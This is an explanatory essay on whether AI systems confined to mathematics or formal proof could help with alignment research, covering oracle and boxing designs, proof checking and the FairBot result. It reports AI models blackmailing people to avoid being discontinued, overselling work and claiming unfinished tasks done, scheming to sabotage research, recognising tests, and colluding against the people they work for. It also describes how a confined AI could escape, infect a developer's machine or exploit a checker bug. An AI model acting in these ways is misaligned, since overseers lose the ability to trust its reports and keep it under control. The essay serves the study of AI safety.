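# Whether AI systems confined to abstract or formal tasks can do alignment research

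## The question and the steps of alignment research

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and to find out whether they do. Short definitions often leave out the second aim. TIME, for example, describes a field working on making AI systems behave as their creators intend. The second aim belongs in the definition because an alignment method is of little use to developers who cannot tell whether it worked.

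Since at least 2022, people in the field have discussed handing much of this work to AI. Some would hand it only to systems that work on mathematics, formal proofs or abstract science, because such systems would know little about people and could do little in the world. It is unclear how much alignment research such systems could do, if any.

The case for using AI labour of any kind is mostly about speed. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), points out that human researchers are slow and scarce. If AI systems take over the work of building more capable AI while safety work waits for people, those people may run out of time. He therefore wants a system that can do every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Jan Leike, who then co-led the "superalignment" team at OpenAI, described much the same aim in *Superalignment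 with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview on the podcast AXRP. He wanted to pass as many of the team's tasks as possible to an automated researcher, then ask it to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

An AI that does alignment research might itself be dangerous. Alignment work touches on human psychology, game theory and computer security, as Carlsmith concedes, and these are awkward subjects to teach a system that nobody yet trusts. The worst case is scheming, in which an AI strategically pursues a hidden objective, because a schemer could sabotage the research meant to catch it. Training may add to the risk. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, by a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, raises the concern that enough reinforcement learning (training by reward) on tasks that influence the world over long periods will select for misaligned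 agents. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes more ordinary problems: today's systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks.

A system that only does mathematics looks better on all these counts. It can learn its subject from material that contains almost nothing about people, and its task ends when the proof is finished. Nobody has to trust the system if it produces formal proofs, which are written so that a small program, the proof checker, can verify every step. A bad proof fails the check no matter how the system describes it. What such a system could contribute depends on what alignment researchers do.

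### One project from start to finish

Anthropic's work on "agentic misalignment" is a convenient example because Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026), written after he moved to the company, describes it from start to finish. He writes that most of the early models trained with heavy reinforcement learning would blackmail people to avoid being discontinued.

Somebody first had to choose this problem over others, which is hard. Much of the field's work concerns systems that do not exist yet, and Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* calls it a central challenge to find concrete technical work that people can do today. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well experienced researchers agree on such choices. AI safety researchers scored research proposals that a model had written, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and scored the proposals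 again. Before the discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal 53 per cent of the time, when chance would give about 50. Among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after the discussion, agreement rose to 68 per cent. The final benchmark keeps only 92 pairs with a wide gap in score, and on these the estimated agreement is 77 per cent. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60 per cent of them, while Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came out near chance. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the ranking of the models means little. The human figures are more informative, though the benchmark deliberately leaves out the close calls that researchers often face.

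The next step is to make the concept precise. Researchers can't measure misalignment directly, so Leike's colleagues defined a procedure for scoring it. They give an AI auditing agent a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant for the dark web, or a shutdown that will go ahead unless humans come to harm. The agent tries to get the target model to misbehave, and a separate model scores the transcript. This score is an alignment proxy, a measurable stand-in for alignment. Whoever picks the scenarios and instructs the judge therefore decides what "misaligned" means for the rest of the project. In theoretical work, the same step produces a specification, which states precisely what a system must do or must never do. It often also produces a world model, a mathematical description of the environment that lets researchers predict the system's effects.

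The next step is the experiment or, in a theoretical project, the proof. The team made examples of good behaviour for the model to imitate, prompts for reinforcement learning, and synthetic data for the reward model, which scores a model's answers during training. Leike reports that agentic misalignment "went to essentially 0" from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 onwards.

A score of zero could mean that the model has changed or that it has learned to recognise a test. The team used whitebox methods, which look at a model's internals, to estimate how much test awareness mattered. For Opus 4.5 they also found and removed a dataset that was causing much of this awareness. The finished model was less aware of tests and less misaligned, which is not what one would expect if the good behaviour had depended on recognising tests. Leike thinks test awareness had some effect, but a minor one compared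 with the team's progress. He offers no controlled comparison, though, and his account does not cover other companies' models.

The last step is to judge how much the result can be trusted and combine it with the other evidence. Leike calls automated auditing "very imperfect" but also the best measure his team has. He considers it alongside fixed test sets, users' impressions and anecdotes, which point to the same conclusion. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) use the term "overall safety assessment" for the resulting estimate, based on all the evidence, of how likely a new AI system is to be safe. They worry that such an assessment can look convincing and still contain unnoticed errors.

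AI already does much of the middle of this sequence. By January 2026 Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code, running standard training and testing workflows mostly by itself, and reading most of the transcripts. People still did more at the two ends. In the early stage of automation that Bowkis and colleagues sketch, humans set the targets and research directions and put together the final assessment. The line between the human and automated work is blurry, however. Bowkis and colleagues note that even an automated search for bad behaviour involves judgments about which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to read a transcript and how to present the results. A reader replying to Leike made the same point about ordinary coding, where a model decides dozens of times what to plot and which patterns to flag.

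None of the AI systems in the project were confined to abstract or formal tasks. An auditing agent that stages a blackmail scenario needs some idea of what blackmail is and why it works on people. That means it needs a human model, which is whatever an AI has learned that lets it predict human judgement, preference or behaviour.

### Four ways to confine an AI

The word "confined" can refer to at least four restrictions, and people who argue about confinement do not always mean the same one. A developer can limit what an AI knows, usually by limiting its training data. Users can limit what they ask the AI to do. An operator can limit what the AI may output, for instance to formal proofs that a checker accepts, and which tools it may use, such as a code interpreter or a network connection.

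Any of these can hold without the others. If people send a general-purpose model nothing but theorems, the questions are narrow, but the model has still learned a great deal about people from the human-written text it was trained on. Carlsmith raises this point against those who hope for AI researchers that have never been exposed to dangerous topics, since general models already have been. Conversely, a model trained only on mathematics may be allowed to return any kind of output. It could hardly persuade anyone to do anything, but it could return a very long program, and somebody might run it.

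Limits on output and tools are also independent of the other limits. A general model that reads a company's internal messages and may answer only "yes" or "no" has a very narrow output, but the question it answers is entirely about people. A chatbot without tools can still discuss anything with its user, including why the user should give it tools. A theorem prover limited to mathematics can delete files if it runs with full permissions on a networked server.

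So an argument for one restriction does not carry over to the next. Limiting a model's knowledge or output directly addresses the risk of manipulation, while removing its network access does not. For the risk that it breaks into other computers, restricting its tools matters most. Some restrictions are also easier to impose than others. Anyone can already ask a general model for only proofs, for free, but a capable model that has never read about people would have to be trained on different data from the start.

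### How people check the work

Steps differ in how well people can tell good work from bad, and Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds on this basis. The first kind tries to improve a measurable score, such as how well a model predicts text or how rarely it flatters its users. In the second, which he calls normal science, people judge whether an experiment was sound and whether the explanation fits the data. They do this fairly well because experimental results can contradict a claim and people can check any mathematics involved. Most of what he calls empirical alignment research, whose claims researchers can test by experiments on AI systems, is normal science. One of his examples is a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues, who trained language models on insecure code and found that the models became notably misaligned.

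The third kind is conceptual research, which people can assess, at the time they need it, only by thinking and arguing about it. His standard examples are philosophy and forecasting, where he considers humanity's record weak. The definition depends only on how people can check a result, so deep conceptual work can still count as normal science. Relativity does, because it made predictions and its mathematics could be checked. Research can also change category. Worries about deceptive AI were once purely theoretical, but some became testable as models improved.

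Carlsmith classes some formal work as normal science and some as conceptual research. He counts mathematics and logic as normal science, because the methods for checking them are strong even without a proof-checking program. Yet he lists "formalizing alignment-relevant concepts" as conceptual. One of his examples is an attempt by Christiano and colleagues in 2024 to define when a model is defendable against backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour. Mathematicians can settle whether a theorem about that definition is correct, but no proof checker can determine whether the definition captures what people were afraid of. A mathematics-only AI's most trustworthy work therefore depends on definitions that people assess by arguing.

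Bowkis and colleagues use different terms, taken from Leike. A crisp task has clear criteria of success on which experts reliably agree, such as proving a stated theorem or writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. *Benchmarking Real Work* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, separates two sources of fuzziness: the goal may be unclear, or it may be difficult to check whether the work has met a clear goal. Fuzzy tasks need not be hard to supervise. People easily recognise a bus in a picture, for example, even though it is difficult to write down what makes it a picture of a bus. The worrying fuzzy tasks are the hard-to-supervise ones, on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so people's approval does not show that the work is correct. Deciding what a near-zero score on an audit implies about a much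 more capable future model is plausibly such a task.

Leike says that decisions of taste take up only a very small part of his team's time, and that a team with all its engineering automated would get far more done even if people kept making those decisions. He may well be right about the time, but the time a decision takes is a poor measure of its importance. A team can pick the wrong proxy in an afternoon and then spend six months improving it. He also admits that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although it spent a good part of 2025 on them in its work on scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge unaided.

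### Three claims

The claim that a confined AI can do alignment research could mean three things. The strongest version is that the AI can do all of the research. A single necessary step that requires a model of humans, or tools the confinement forbids, would be enough to refute that version.

A much weaker claim is that a confined system can do a useful part of alignment research. Doing a useful part is far from doing all of it, because the work people still do by hand limits the overall speed. In the 2023 interview, Leike said machines would have to do 99 or 99.9 per cent of the tasks to raise output by between ten and a thousand times. If people keep 1 per cent of the work and do it at their old speed, the research goes at most a hundred times faster, however fast the machines are. If they keep half, it goes at most twice as fast. Doubling the output of a small field would still be welcome,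 and a theorem that no human would have found would be useful however long it took to find.

The last claim, which lies between the other two, is that a confined AI could do enough alignment research to make the rest safe to automate. General models would then do the fuzzy work, and the confined system's results would give people grounds to trust those models with it. Carlsmith makes a similar argument about empirical alignment research, but that research involves running experiments on models trained on large amounts of internet text, so supporters of confinement cannot simply reuse his argument. They would have to name particular results that a system working on mathematics or abstract science could deliver, and show how those results would help anyone check non-mathematical judgements.

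## Designs for an AI that works only on mathematics or abstract science

The main designs for an AI that works only on mathematics or science differ mostly in how much the system may return to its users, from a single bit to a full design for a new technology. A system that returns more can be more useful, but its users also have more output that they could misjudge.

### From a single bit to a new technology

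The narrowest design comes at the end of *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others on the explanatory website Arbital. Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways it could do harm. When she seals it in a chamber on the Moon with one radio link and runs it inside three layers of simulation, Bob replies that it can still manipulate the person who reads its answers. When she withholds all information about humans, he suspects it could deduce a great deal from its own code. She then limits its answers to a few bits and controls their timing, since a delay can also carry a message. But if she uses those bits to ask which of two policies is better for the world, an AI with the wrong goals could pick the one that helps some future hostile AI.

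Alice's last version drops questions about the world. People choose a theorem in advance, stated in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a standard set of axioms for most ordinary mathematics. The AI searches for a proof and passes it to a verifier, which outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it is not. Thermite then destroys the verifier. The dialogue doesn't specify how to train the AI, because the safety comes from the limit on output. If the verifier works, people can trust a 1 whatever the AI's goals are. They can conclude much less from a 0, because the theorem may have no proof, the proof may be too hard to find, or the AI may have found it and withheld it.

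A perfect oracle of this kind cannot exist, as *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know* explains using the standard axioms for whole numbers. Suppose we ask the oracle whether the axioms prove that a given computer program eventually stops. If it answers yes, the program stops. If it answers no, the program never stops, because if the program did stop, writing out its steps would give a proof that it stops. The oracle could therefore tell which programs stop, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

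A real oracle could handle only proofs up to some length. A commenter on Arbital calls the box equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a good SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The same discussion shows how to get long answers from a one-bit system. A user asks whether a solution exists that begins with 1, uses the answer to fix the first binary digit, and then asks about the second. A thousand questions recover a thousand-digit solution, so the output is narrow only if people ask few questions.

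Bob agrees that the complete system might work, but he considers it useless because researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, rarely know exactly which theorem they want. He says the box would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but would advance MIRI's own field by perhaps a week or a month. Alice then suggests letting the AI propose theorems. Bob objects that this would give it a rich output channel and many ways to influence the design of future AI.

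*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) proposes a mathematical oracle that returns full answers. It starts from computer algebra systems such as Maple and Mathematica, which solve equations and integrals using algorithms that programmers write by hand, without training. These systems are occasionally wrong. One gave x = 1 as the solution to an equation that is undefined at x = 1, because it had simplified a fraction before solving. Similarly, the usual formula for the integral of x to the power n divides by n + 1, so it fails at n = −1, where the right answer is the logarithm of x.

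Proof assistants such as Isabelle and Lean check each step from the axioms, but they tend to be weak at simplifying expressions. Sarma and Hay propose combining them with computer algebra systems such as Maple. In one of their examples, which neither program could complete alone, Isabelle sets up a proof by induction that n⁵ is at most 5ⁿ for every whole number n from 5 upwards, and Maple expands (x + 1)⁵. In the strictest arrangement, the proof assistant also proves every simplification that the algebra system makes. That would take a lot of work, since the existing algebra systems took many hundreds of person-years to write.

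The safety argument concerns a larger AI that uses the mathematical oracle as a component. Flaws in the oracle could help the larger AI mislead its users with answers that are hard to verify. A sound oracle removes that risk but does not limit the larger AI's knowledge or goals. For general question-answering AIs, Sarma and Hay list cruder controls, such as resetting the system after each question so that it cannot spread a manipulation over many answers.

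Donald Hobson, a Cambridge mathematics graduate, wanted a prover that also supplies new ideas, and he posted several versions of the design on LessWrong in 2023 and 2024. *Squeezing foundations research assistance out of formal logic narrow AI* (2023) proposes that people first type in definitions of common mathematical concepts, but no proofs. Each definition is built from earlier ones, down to the axioms of set theory. A computer then generates random statements that obey the grammar of the formal language, and the model learns by trying to prove or disprove them. People also define how programs in the language Lisp behave, so that "Will program X do Y?" becomes a mathematical question.

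Researchers next pick a toy problem and search for short programs that solve it and about which the model can prove many short theorems. Hobson bets that the ideas alignment research lacks are like probability theory, which is simple and can be specified by a few theorems. He expects the search to need a lot of tuning, and might discard theorems that hold even for trivial programs, that have very short proofs, or that a second model a tenth of the size can also prove. In a 2024 version, he would score a theorem by how often assuming it helps the prover prove or disprove random statements. The false statement 1 = 2 would score very highly, since anything follows from it, so the score only makes sense for statements that have been proved separately.

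People then read the programs and theorems. Hobson considers it safe to keep adjusting the search, because the training data contain very little about psychology, physics or the processor the model runs on. Training also barely rewards the model for predicting what people will ask, or why.

A companion proposal, *AI that shouldn't work, yet kind of does* (2023), adds a language model that turns informal questions into formal ones and sends them to the prover, so the user can just ask for a research paper. This is more convenient, but it gives up the limit on the system's knowledge, because the language model learns from discussions of politics and economics as well as mathematical papers.

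*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes the broadest design, "STEM AI". Developers train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics, such as how a protein folds, and it returns solutions. They also use transparency tools to check that it reasons only about a permitted range of subjects, which is its "sandbox". The computer itself need not be sealed. Hubinger says that such a system can't do alignment work, but that its economic benefits could be huge. A model without a detailed picture of human behaviour should also be much worse at deceiving people.

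### Why keep people out of the training data

Hubinger takes this last point from Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They imagine an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers are not quite sure it is safe, so they first try it on made-up cities. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and arguments in their favour. Kumar and Garrabrant ask whether the developers should now run it on the real city.

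Reviewers want a good design, but they can observe only whether a design looks good to them. An AI that knows about transport and nothing about human judgement will win approval mostly by producing better designs, and otherwise by luck. An AI with an accurate human model can also win approval by suiting the design to the reviewers. If a bad design that looks good is easier to come up with than a good one, an AI that is trying to please will tend to produce the bad one. An equally convincing plan is therefore weaker evidence of quality when it comes from the second AI.

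Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose that one design in ten is good and that good designs always look good to reviewers. If the AI knows nothing about its reviewers, perhaps 5 per cent of its bad designs look good by accident, and about 69 per cent of the designs that pass review are good. If the AI knows the reviewers well enough to make 80 per cent of its bad designs look good, only about 12 per cent of the designs that pass are good, although the AI produces just as many good designs as before.

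Kumar and Garrabrant call what the reviewers have lost an independent audit, and they compare it to an exam, where a high score means more if the student has studied the subject rather than past papers. They admit that leaving out human models does not remove the problem entirely. If the developers reject each flawed design and debug the system until something passes, they are also selecting for designs that fool them. But this selection pressure acts only when people audit and debug, whereas with a human model it acts inside the system and much more often.

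Human models also make bugs more dangerous. A programming error that reverses the sign of an AI's objective would make a puzzle-solving AI avoid solving puzzles, but it would make an AI designed to satisfy human preferences work against them, which is far worse. Even without a bug, outsiders can try to control an AI that cares about human values by threatening those values. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that the worst outcomes are more likely with human models, because those outcomes depend on information about people.

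Kumar and Garrabrant's most familiar worry about AI systems that model people is manipulation. A system with a good psychological model can work out which mistakes its overseers will make and which loopholes they will miss. Kumar and Garrabrant think that a system that models people accurately is only a small change away from one that manipulates them. They also raise two more speculative concerns. A detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and modelling goal-directed beings might produce goal-directed parts inside the AI, though they think the added risk from this is small. They do not present their case against human models as decisive, and they give several reasons why avoiding such models would be difficult.

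### How the confinement could fail

Hubinger doubts that restricting an AI to science and mathematics is enough. He expects that, in the limit, the best STEM AIs would acquire goals that are useful for almost any purpose, such as gaining resources, and that these goals would set them against people. Keeping the model from thinking about anything outside its sandbox might prevent this, but the model could still create other models that think about forbidden subjects. For example, the best solution to an engineering problem may be a program that learns, and the first model's training would not limit what that program learns.

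Hubinger sees two possible remedies. Developers could stop the model from running any optimisation of its own, meaning an internal search for whatever best meets some goal. Or they could ensure any such search is "myopic", so that it evaluates answers by a fixed standard, regardless of their consequences. Both remedies require transparency tools that can recognise optimisation inside a model. In discussing a related design, he calls it an open question whether there is a sensible way to distinguish optimising from modelling.

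Hobson's prover could produce the same danger in its output. It looks for short programs with interesting properties, and a powerful AI might be one of them. One candidate is AIXI-tl, a theoretical AI that is simple to define, far too slow to use and not designed to be friendly to people. A search that finds AIXI-tl may well find something faster. *Squeezing foundations research assistance out of formal logic narrow AI* therefore warns against giving the programs large amounts of computing power. It recommends that people only read the programs, with no software installed that could run them. Safety would then depend on every reader choosing not to run them, and the most interested readers would be people who build AI.

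An AI might also run inside the prover, if a question described its program and the proof simulated it. Hobson thinks this would be very inefficient. If a proof is limited to a million symbols and simulates a program one step at a time, it can cover at most about a million steps. A commenter on *AI that shouldn't work, yet kind of does* worried much more about the language model. Nobody has solved alignment yet, so a user who wants a correct paper on it might ask for one dated 2045. The language model would then have to predict who will be writing papers in 2045. If it predicts a misaligned AI, it may write what such an AI would write. A reply in the thread said that training hardly rewards such elaborate forecasting, which would improve the model's predictions by at most one bit in obscure cases. This is all quite speculative, and the worry about the language model arises only because it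 was trained on human writing.

A prover without a language model would still get some clues about its makers. Kumar and Garrabrant note that even abstract puzzles contain information about the people who designed them, especially when the designers have tuned them to represent human problems. Random statements should reveal less, but the prover could still learn about people from Hobson's definitions, which amount to a list of what human mathematicians find interesting, and from Lisp, which humans invented.

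People on an alignment forum argued about whether a superhuman proof assistant could use what it knows to break out of its computer. One side held that an AI trained on pure mathematics need not know that a physical world exists, because developers could train it by self-play without outside data, and nobody can derive the physical world from the axioms of arithmetic. This side would also have allowed programming in the training data if developers removed variable names and other human traces.

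One critic replied that nobody knows how to secure a computer against human attackers, let alone against a superhuman program already running on it. The critic argued that the program could take over its machine and infect a developer's computer when the developer logged in to debug it, without needing to know anything about everyday human life. The critic also doubted that developers would spend millions of dollars training a model and then measure only its performance on proofs.

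An attack on a computer requires knowledge of computers rather than of people, but a prover that can only send symbols to a proof checker has little way to gain that knowledge except by experimenting on the checker. If the checker has a bug that makes it accept false proofs, training by reward may well find it, even if the model has no concept of a computer. The likely result is a false theorem, which is bad but much less serious than an escape. The two sides also disagreed less than it first seemed. The defender of the mathematics-only AI allowed that an immensely powerful agent might get out, claimed only that a slightly superhuman one would be relatively safe, and did not believe that a mathematics-only AI would save the world.

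### Data that would look the same in another universe

David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, has proposed a much stricter test for training data. Developers should use only inputs that would be just as likely in a universe where the makers of AI were octopus minds made of organosilicon and atoms obeyed the Bohr model, an early and incorrect theory of the atom. Probability theory explains why this would work. Evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses according to how likely each makes it:

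new odds = old odds × P(inputs | our universe) / P(inputs | octopus universe)

If the inputs pass the test, the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change. This is true however intelligent the system is, because the inputs contain no evidence about which universe it is in. No other argument for these designs holds regardless of the system's intelligence. However, the test doesn't rule out inferences about what the two universes share. Both contain computers and somebody who wants theorems, so a clever enough system might still infer that it has an audience. The test also covers only the inputs, so Bob's worry about an AI that studies its own code needs a separate answer.

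*I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, another LessWrong post, starts from Dalrymple's argument that a sandbox can keep a program from learning through side channels, such as quirks of the hardware. The post predicts that, with careful data selection and an improved version of WebAssembly, a format for running code in isolation, the probability of such a leak is zero, and it expects no loss of performance. Zero is too confident for any real software, and a critic on the forum disputed the claim about performance. The critic argued that designing a faster processor requires detailed knowledge of today's factories, tools and compilers, and that very little of this would be the same under different physics. A defender of the approach accepted that this might be a big concern.

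Few of the designs pass Dalrymple's test. Random statements in set theory pass, though perhaps not fully, because the octopuses might have preferred other axioms. Hobson's definitions come fairly close. STEM AI would fail once its training included proteins, because proteins depend on how atoms actually behave. The test hardly applies to Sarma and Hay's algebra systems, because they do not learn from data.

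The strongest mathematical systems of 2026 are not confined to mathematics. They are general-purpose language models, or programs built around one, and they learned from enormous amounts of human writing before anyone trained them further on mathematics. Sarma and Hay did not expect this in 2017, when they saw little reason to think that machine learning would absorb computer algebra. Systems that sound independent of human text often rely on it too. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024, writes formal proofs, but it combined reinforcement learning with a pretrained language model and practised on human problems that another language model had translated into formal language. Absolute Zero Reasoner, a system from 2025, invents its own tasks and learns by solving them, with no human-curated examples. However, one version started from Meta's language model Llama, and it produced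 a chain of reasoning about outsmarting machines and "less intelligent humans", which a system trained only on random theorems would be unlikely to produce.

*Boxing might work but we wont use it* (2023) argues that keeping a powerful AI off the internet and papers about AI out of its training data might work, but that people would not bother. By then OpenAI and Microsoft had already put what appeared to be GPT-4 into the search engine Bing, with direct access to the internet.

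These systems have learned a great deal about what people find convincing, so ignorance of people no longer protects against manipulation, and Kumar and Garrabrant's point about bugs applies in full. Limits on output still help. For formal proofs, the audit argument also still applies, because a proof checker has no psychology to exploit. In the numerical example, the share of bad work that passes review would stay near zero no matter how well the AI understood people. Manipulation becomes a risk again when a person has to judge instead of the checker, for instance when the model proposes which theorem to prove.

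## What formal proof can contribute

A proof checker can settle whether a proof is valid, but people start research projects with a worry, not with a formal statement and a list of axioms. They have to turn that worry into a theorem, then work out what the theorem implies about the worry.

### From a worry to a checked theorem

Suppose a developer worries that a program might delete files without permission. Someone first has to state in a formal language such as Lean that it won't, which requires defining a run of the program, a deletion and a permission. A first attempt might be "in every run that finishes, the user has permitted each deletion". An AI then searches for a proof by any method, including guesswork, and passes the result to Lean's proof checker, called the kernel. The developer then reads the formal statement and decides whether to use the program.

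An accepted proof rules out most of the usual errors in mathematical arguments, such as a forgotten case or a lemma that doesn't exist. Feldman and Karbasi (2025) describe a typical error in *Gödel Test*, where they asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to prove new results in combinatorial optimisation. Its first answer used an inequality that holds only under a certain condition, which it neither stated nor checked. The answer was otherwise nearly right, so a hurried reader might have missed the error. Lean would have rejected the step until somebody proved the condition.

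Lean's check still has a few loopholes. A file may contain the word "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof. It may also declare extra axioms or use the command native_decide, which relies on compiled code that the kernel does not check. Anyone can search for these. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a review of ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs, found none in the main files.

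Checking that the statement is the right one is harder, because the kernel has no access to what people meant. noze writes that a mistake in the translation causes no visible failure and leaves "a theorem that is true and off target". The statement about deleting files contains such a mistake, since it covers only runs that finish. A program that deletes everything and then loops forever has no finished runs, so it satisfies the statement. Lean's conventions can also cause mistakes. In its standard library, dividing by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning without warning.

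The mistake can also be in the original problem, before anyone formalizes it in Lean. In November 2025 Boris Alexeev gave Aristotle, a prover made by the company Harmonic, a problem of Paul Erdős's about writing large numbers as sums of powers. Aristotle found a proof within hours, and Lean accepted it. The mathematician Terence Tao explained at the time that Erdős had stated the problem in three papers and left out a key condition in two of them. Without that condition, the problem is easier because the answer follows from a known result. Aristotle had solved this easier version, and no proof checker could have caught the error, because it was in Erdős's own wording.

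Problems with such slips are often easier, so they should be more common among a prover's successes than among its attempts. Suppose that 5 per cent of the statements in a collection contain slips that make them easy, and that a prover solves 90 per cent of these and 30 per cent of the rest. About 14 per cent of its successes are then proofs of something other than the intended problem. These numbers are invented, but the problem is familiar to people who maintain such collections. Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures*, the index page for a Google DeepMind library of open problems written in Lean, invites contributors to repair "misformalisations".

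*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, describes a hypothetical tool for proving inequalities that returns a correct proof of something weaker than its user intended. Proofs about software can have the same problem. Mathematicians become suspicious when a famous problem is solved too easily, but a safety property of a new program has no history of failed attempts, so an easy proof would not raise the same suspicion.

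### FairBot against FairBot

Some alignment questions are already mathematical. One that is short enough to work through in full concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so standard game theory predicts that both defect.

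*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies games between programs that can read each other's source code. If a program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, two versions of it written in different programming languages will defect against each other. The paper's FairBot instead cooperates exactly when Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, proves that the opponent cooperates with it. As long as those axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

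It is much less obvious what FairBot does against itself. Each copy is looking for a proof about the other, and it seems that neither search could ever get started. Write p for "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" and □p for "Peano arithmetic proves p". Since the opponent is FairBot, FairBot's definition says:

p ↔ □p

So p is true exactly when it is provable. This alone doesn't tell us whether p is true, because p could be true and provable or false and unprovable.

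Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, decides between the two. By this theorem, if Peano arithmetic proves □p → p, then it proves p. Peano arithmetic does prove □p → p, because this is half of FairBot's definition. Therefore it proves p, and FairBot cooperates with itself.

This looks like getting something for nothing, so it is worth seeing why Löb's theorem is true. Gödel's technique for building sentences that refer to themselves gives a sentence L that Peano arithmetic proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then p", or □L → p. Peano arithmetic then proves each of these lines:

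1. □L → □(□L → p), because L provably implies □L → p.
2. □L → (□□L → □p), because a proof of an implication and a proof of its first half combine into a proof of its second half.
3. □L → □p, because Peano arithmetic also proves □L → □□L: if a proof exists, so does a proof that it exists.
4. □L → p, from line 3 and □p → p.
5. L, because line 4 is equivalent to L.
6. □L, because line 5 has just proved L.
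7. p, from lines 4 and 6.

FairBot enters the argument only at line 4. The argument works only for a program that acts when it finds a proof.

The two players don't have to be copies. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does. Then □A → B and □B → A, which together imply □(A and B) → (A and B). Löb's theorem applies to this as before. Barasz and colleagues conclude that FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different languages or, within limits, search for proofs in different formal systems.

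A real program also has to stop searching at some point. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. This result implies that a FairBot that checks only proofs of up to k symbols still cooperates with itself if k is large enough. Levine lists how large k must be as an open problem.

The theorem also shows that two bots that cooperate by default can defect against each other, while two that defect by default can cooperate. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) call the limited FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They compare it with CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. A programmer might prefer CUPOD because it seems friendlier, and DUPOC does cooperate with itself, but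 CUPOD does not. Let q be the statement that CUPOD defects against itself. If q has a short enough proof, CUPOD finds it and defects, which makes q true. The limited version of Löb's theorem then implies q. Critch, Dennis and Russell report that most computer science graduate students guess wrongly about DUPOC even after a few minutes of thought and discussion.

An AI that had seen only mathematics could have found every line of these derivations, since nothing in them concerns people, but it would not have known why anyone cared about them. Someone had to decide that the Prisoner's Dilemma was a useful model of cooperation between AIs. Someone also has to judge whether the result is good news, since, as Levine points out, AIs able to read each other's code could also collude against the people they work for. The theorem does not establish whether a neural network resembles a short program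 that another program can reason about, which is a question about real systems.

### How good AI has become at proving things

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased internal model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

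International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* mentions a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. Another manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, which is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had not confirmed either claim when the article appeared, and an independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

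Nobody outside OpenAI can easily tell how many of the results a machine has checked. OpenAI says it has written "many of the proofs" in Lean and will add more, but its announcement gives no number or share. OpenAI warns that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. The success rate is also unclear, because one family can contain several results and OpenAI published only those it considered significant. The figure of about 9 per cent obtained by dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems therefore means little.

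It is also hard to judge how much people helped. The panel had asked AI companies to disclose their models, prompts and computing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. International Business Times reports that OpenAI estimated the computing but did not name the model or publish the prompts. Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* reports that, for its ten results with Lean proofs, OpenAI said the system produced the arguments and humans helped formalise them.

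*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gives firmer numbers for much less famous problems. Other researchers had already translated 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences into Lean. Adamczewski, who works at the research institute Epoch AI, gave these to general language models with a minimal set of tools, and the models settled 147 of them at up to $50 per attempt. On a random subset of 100, the best model settled 44 per cent with a budget of $200 per attempt. Giving the models 476,000 research papers to search didn't help. Most of these conjectures have probably received little attention, so the results show that AI can do some original mathematics cheaply, but not that the mathematics is important.

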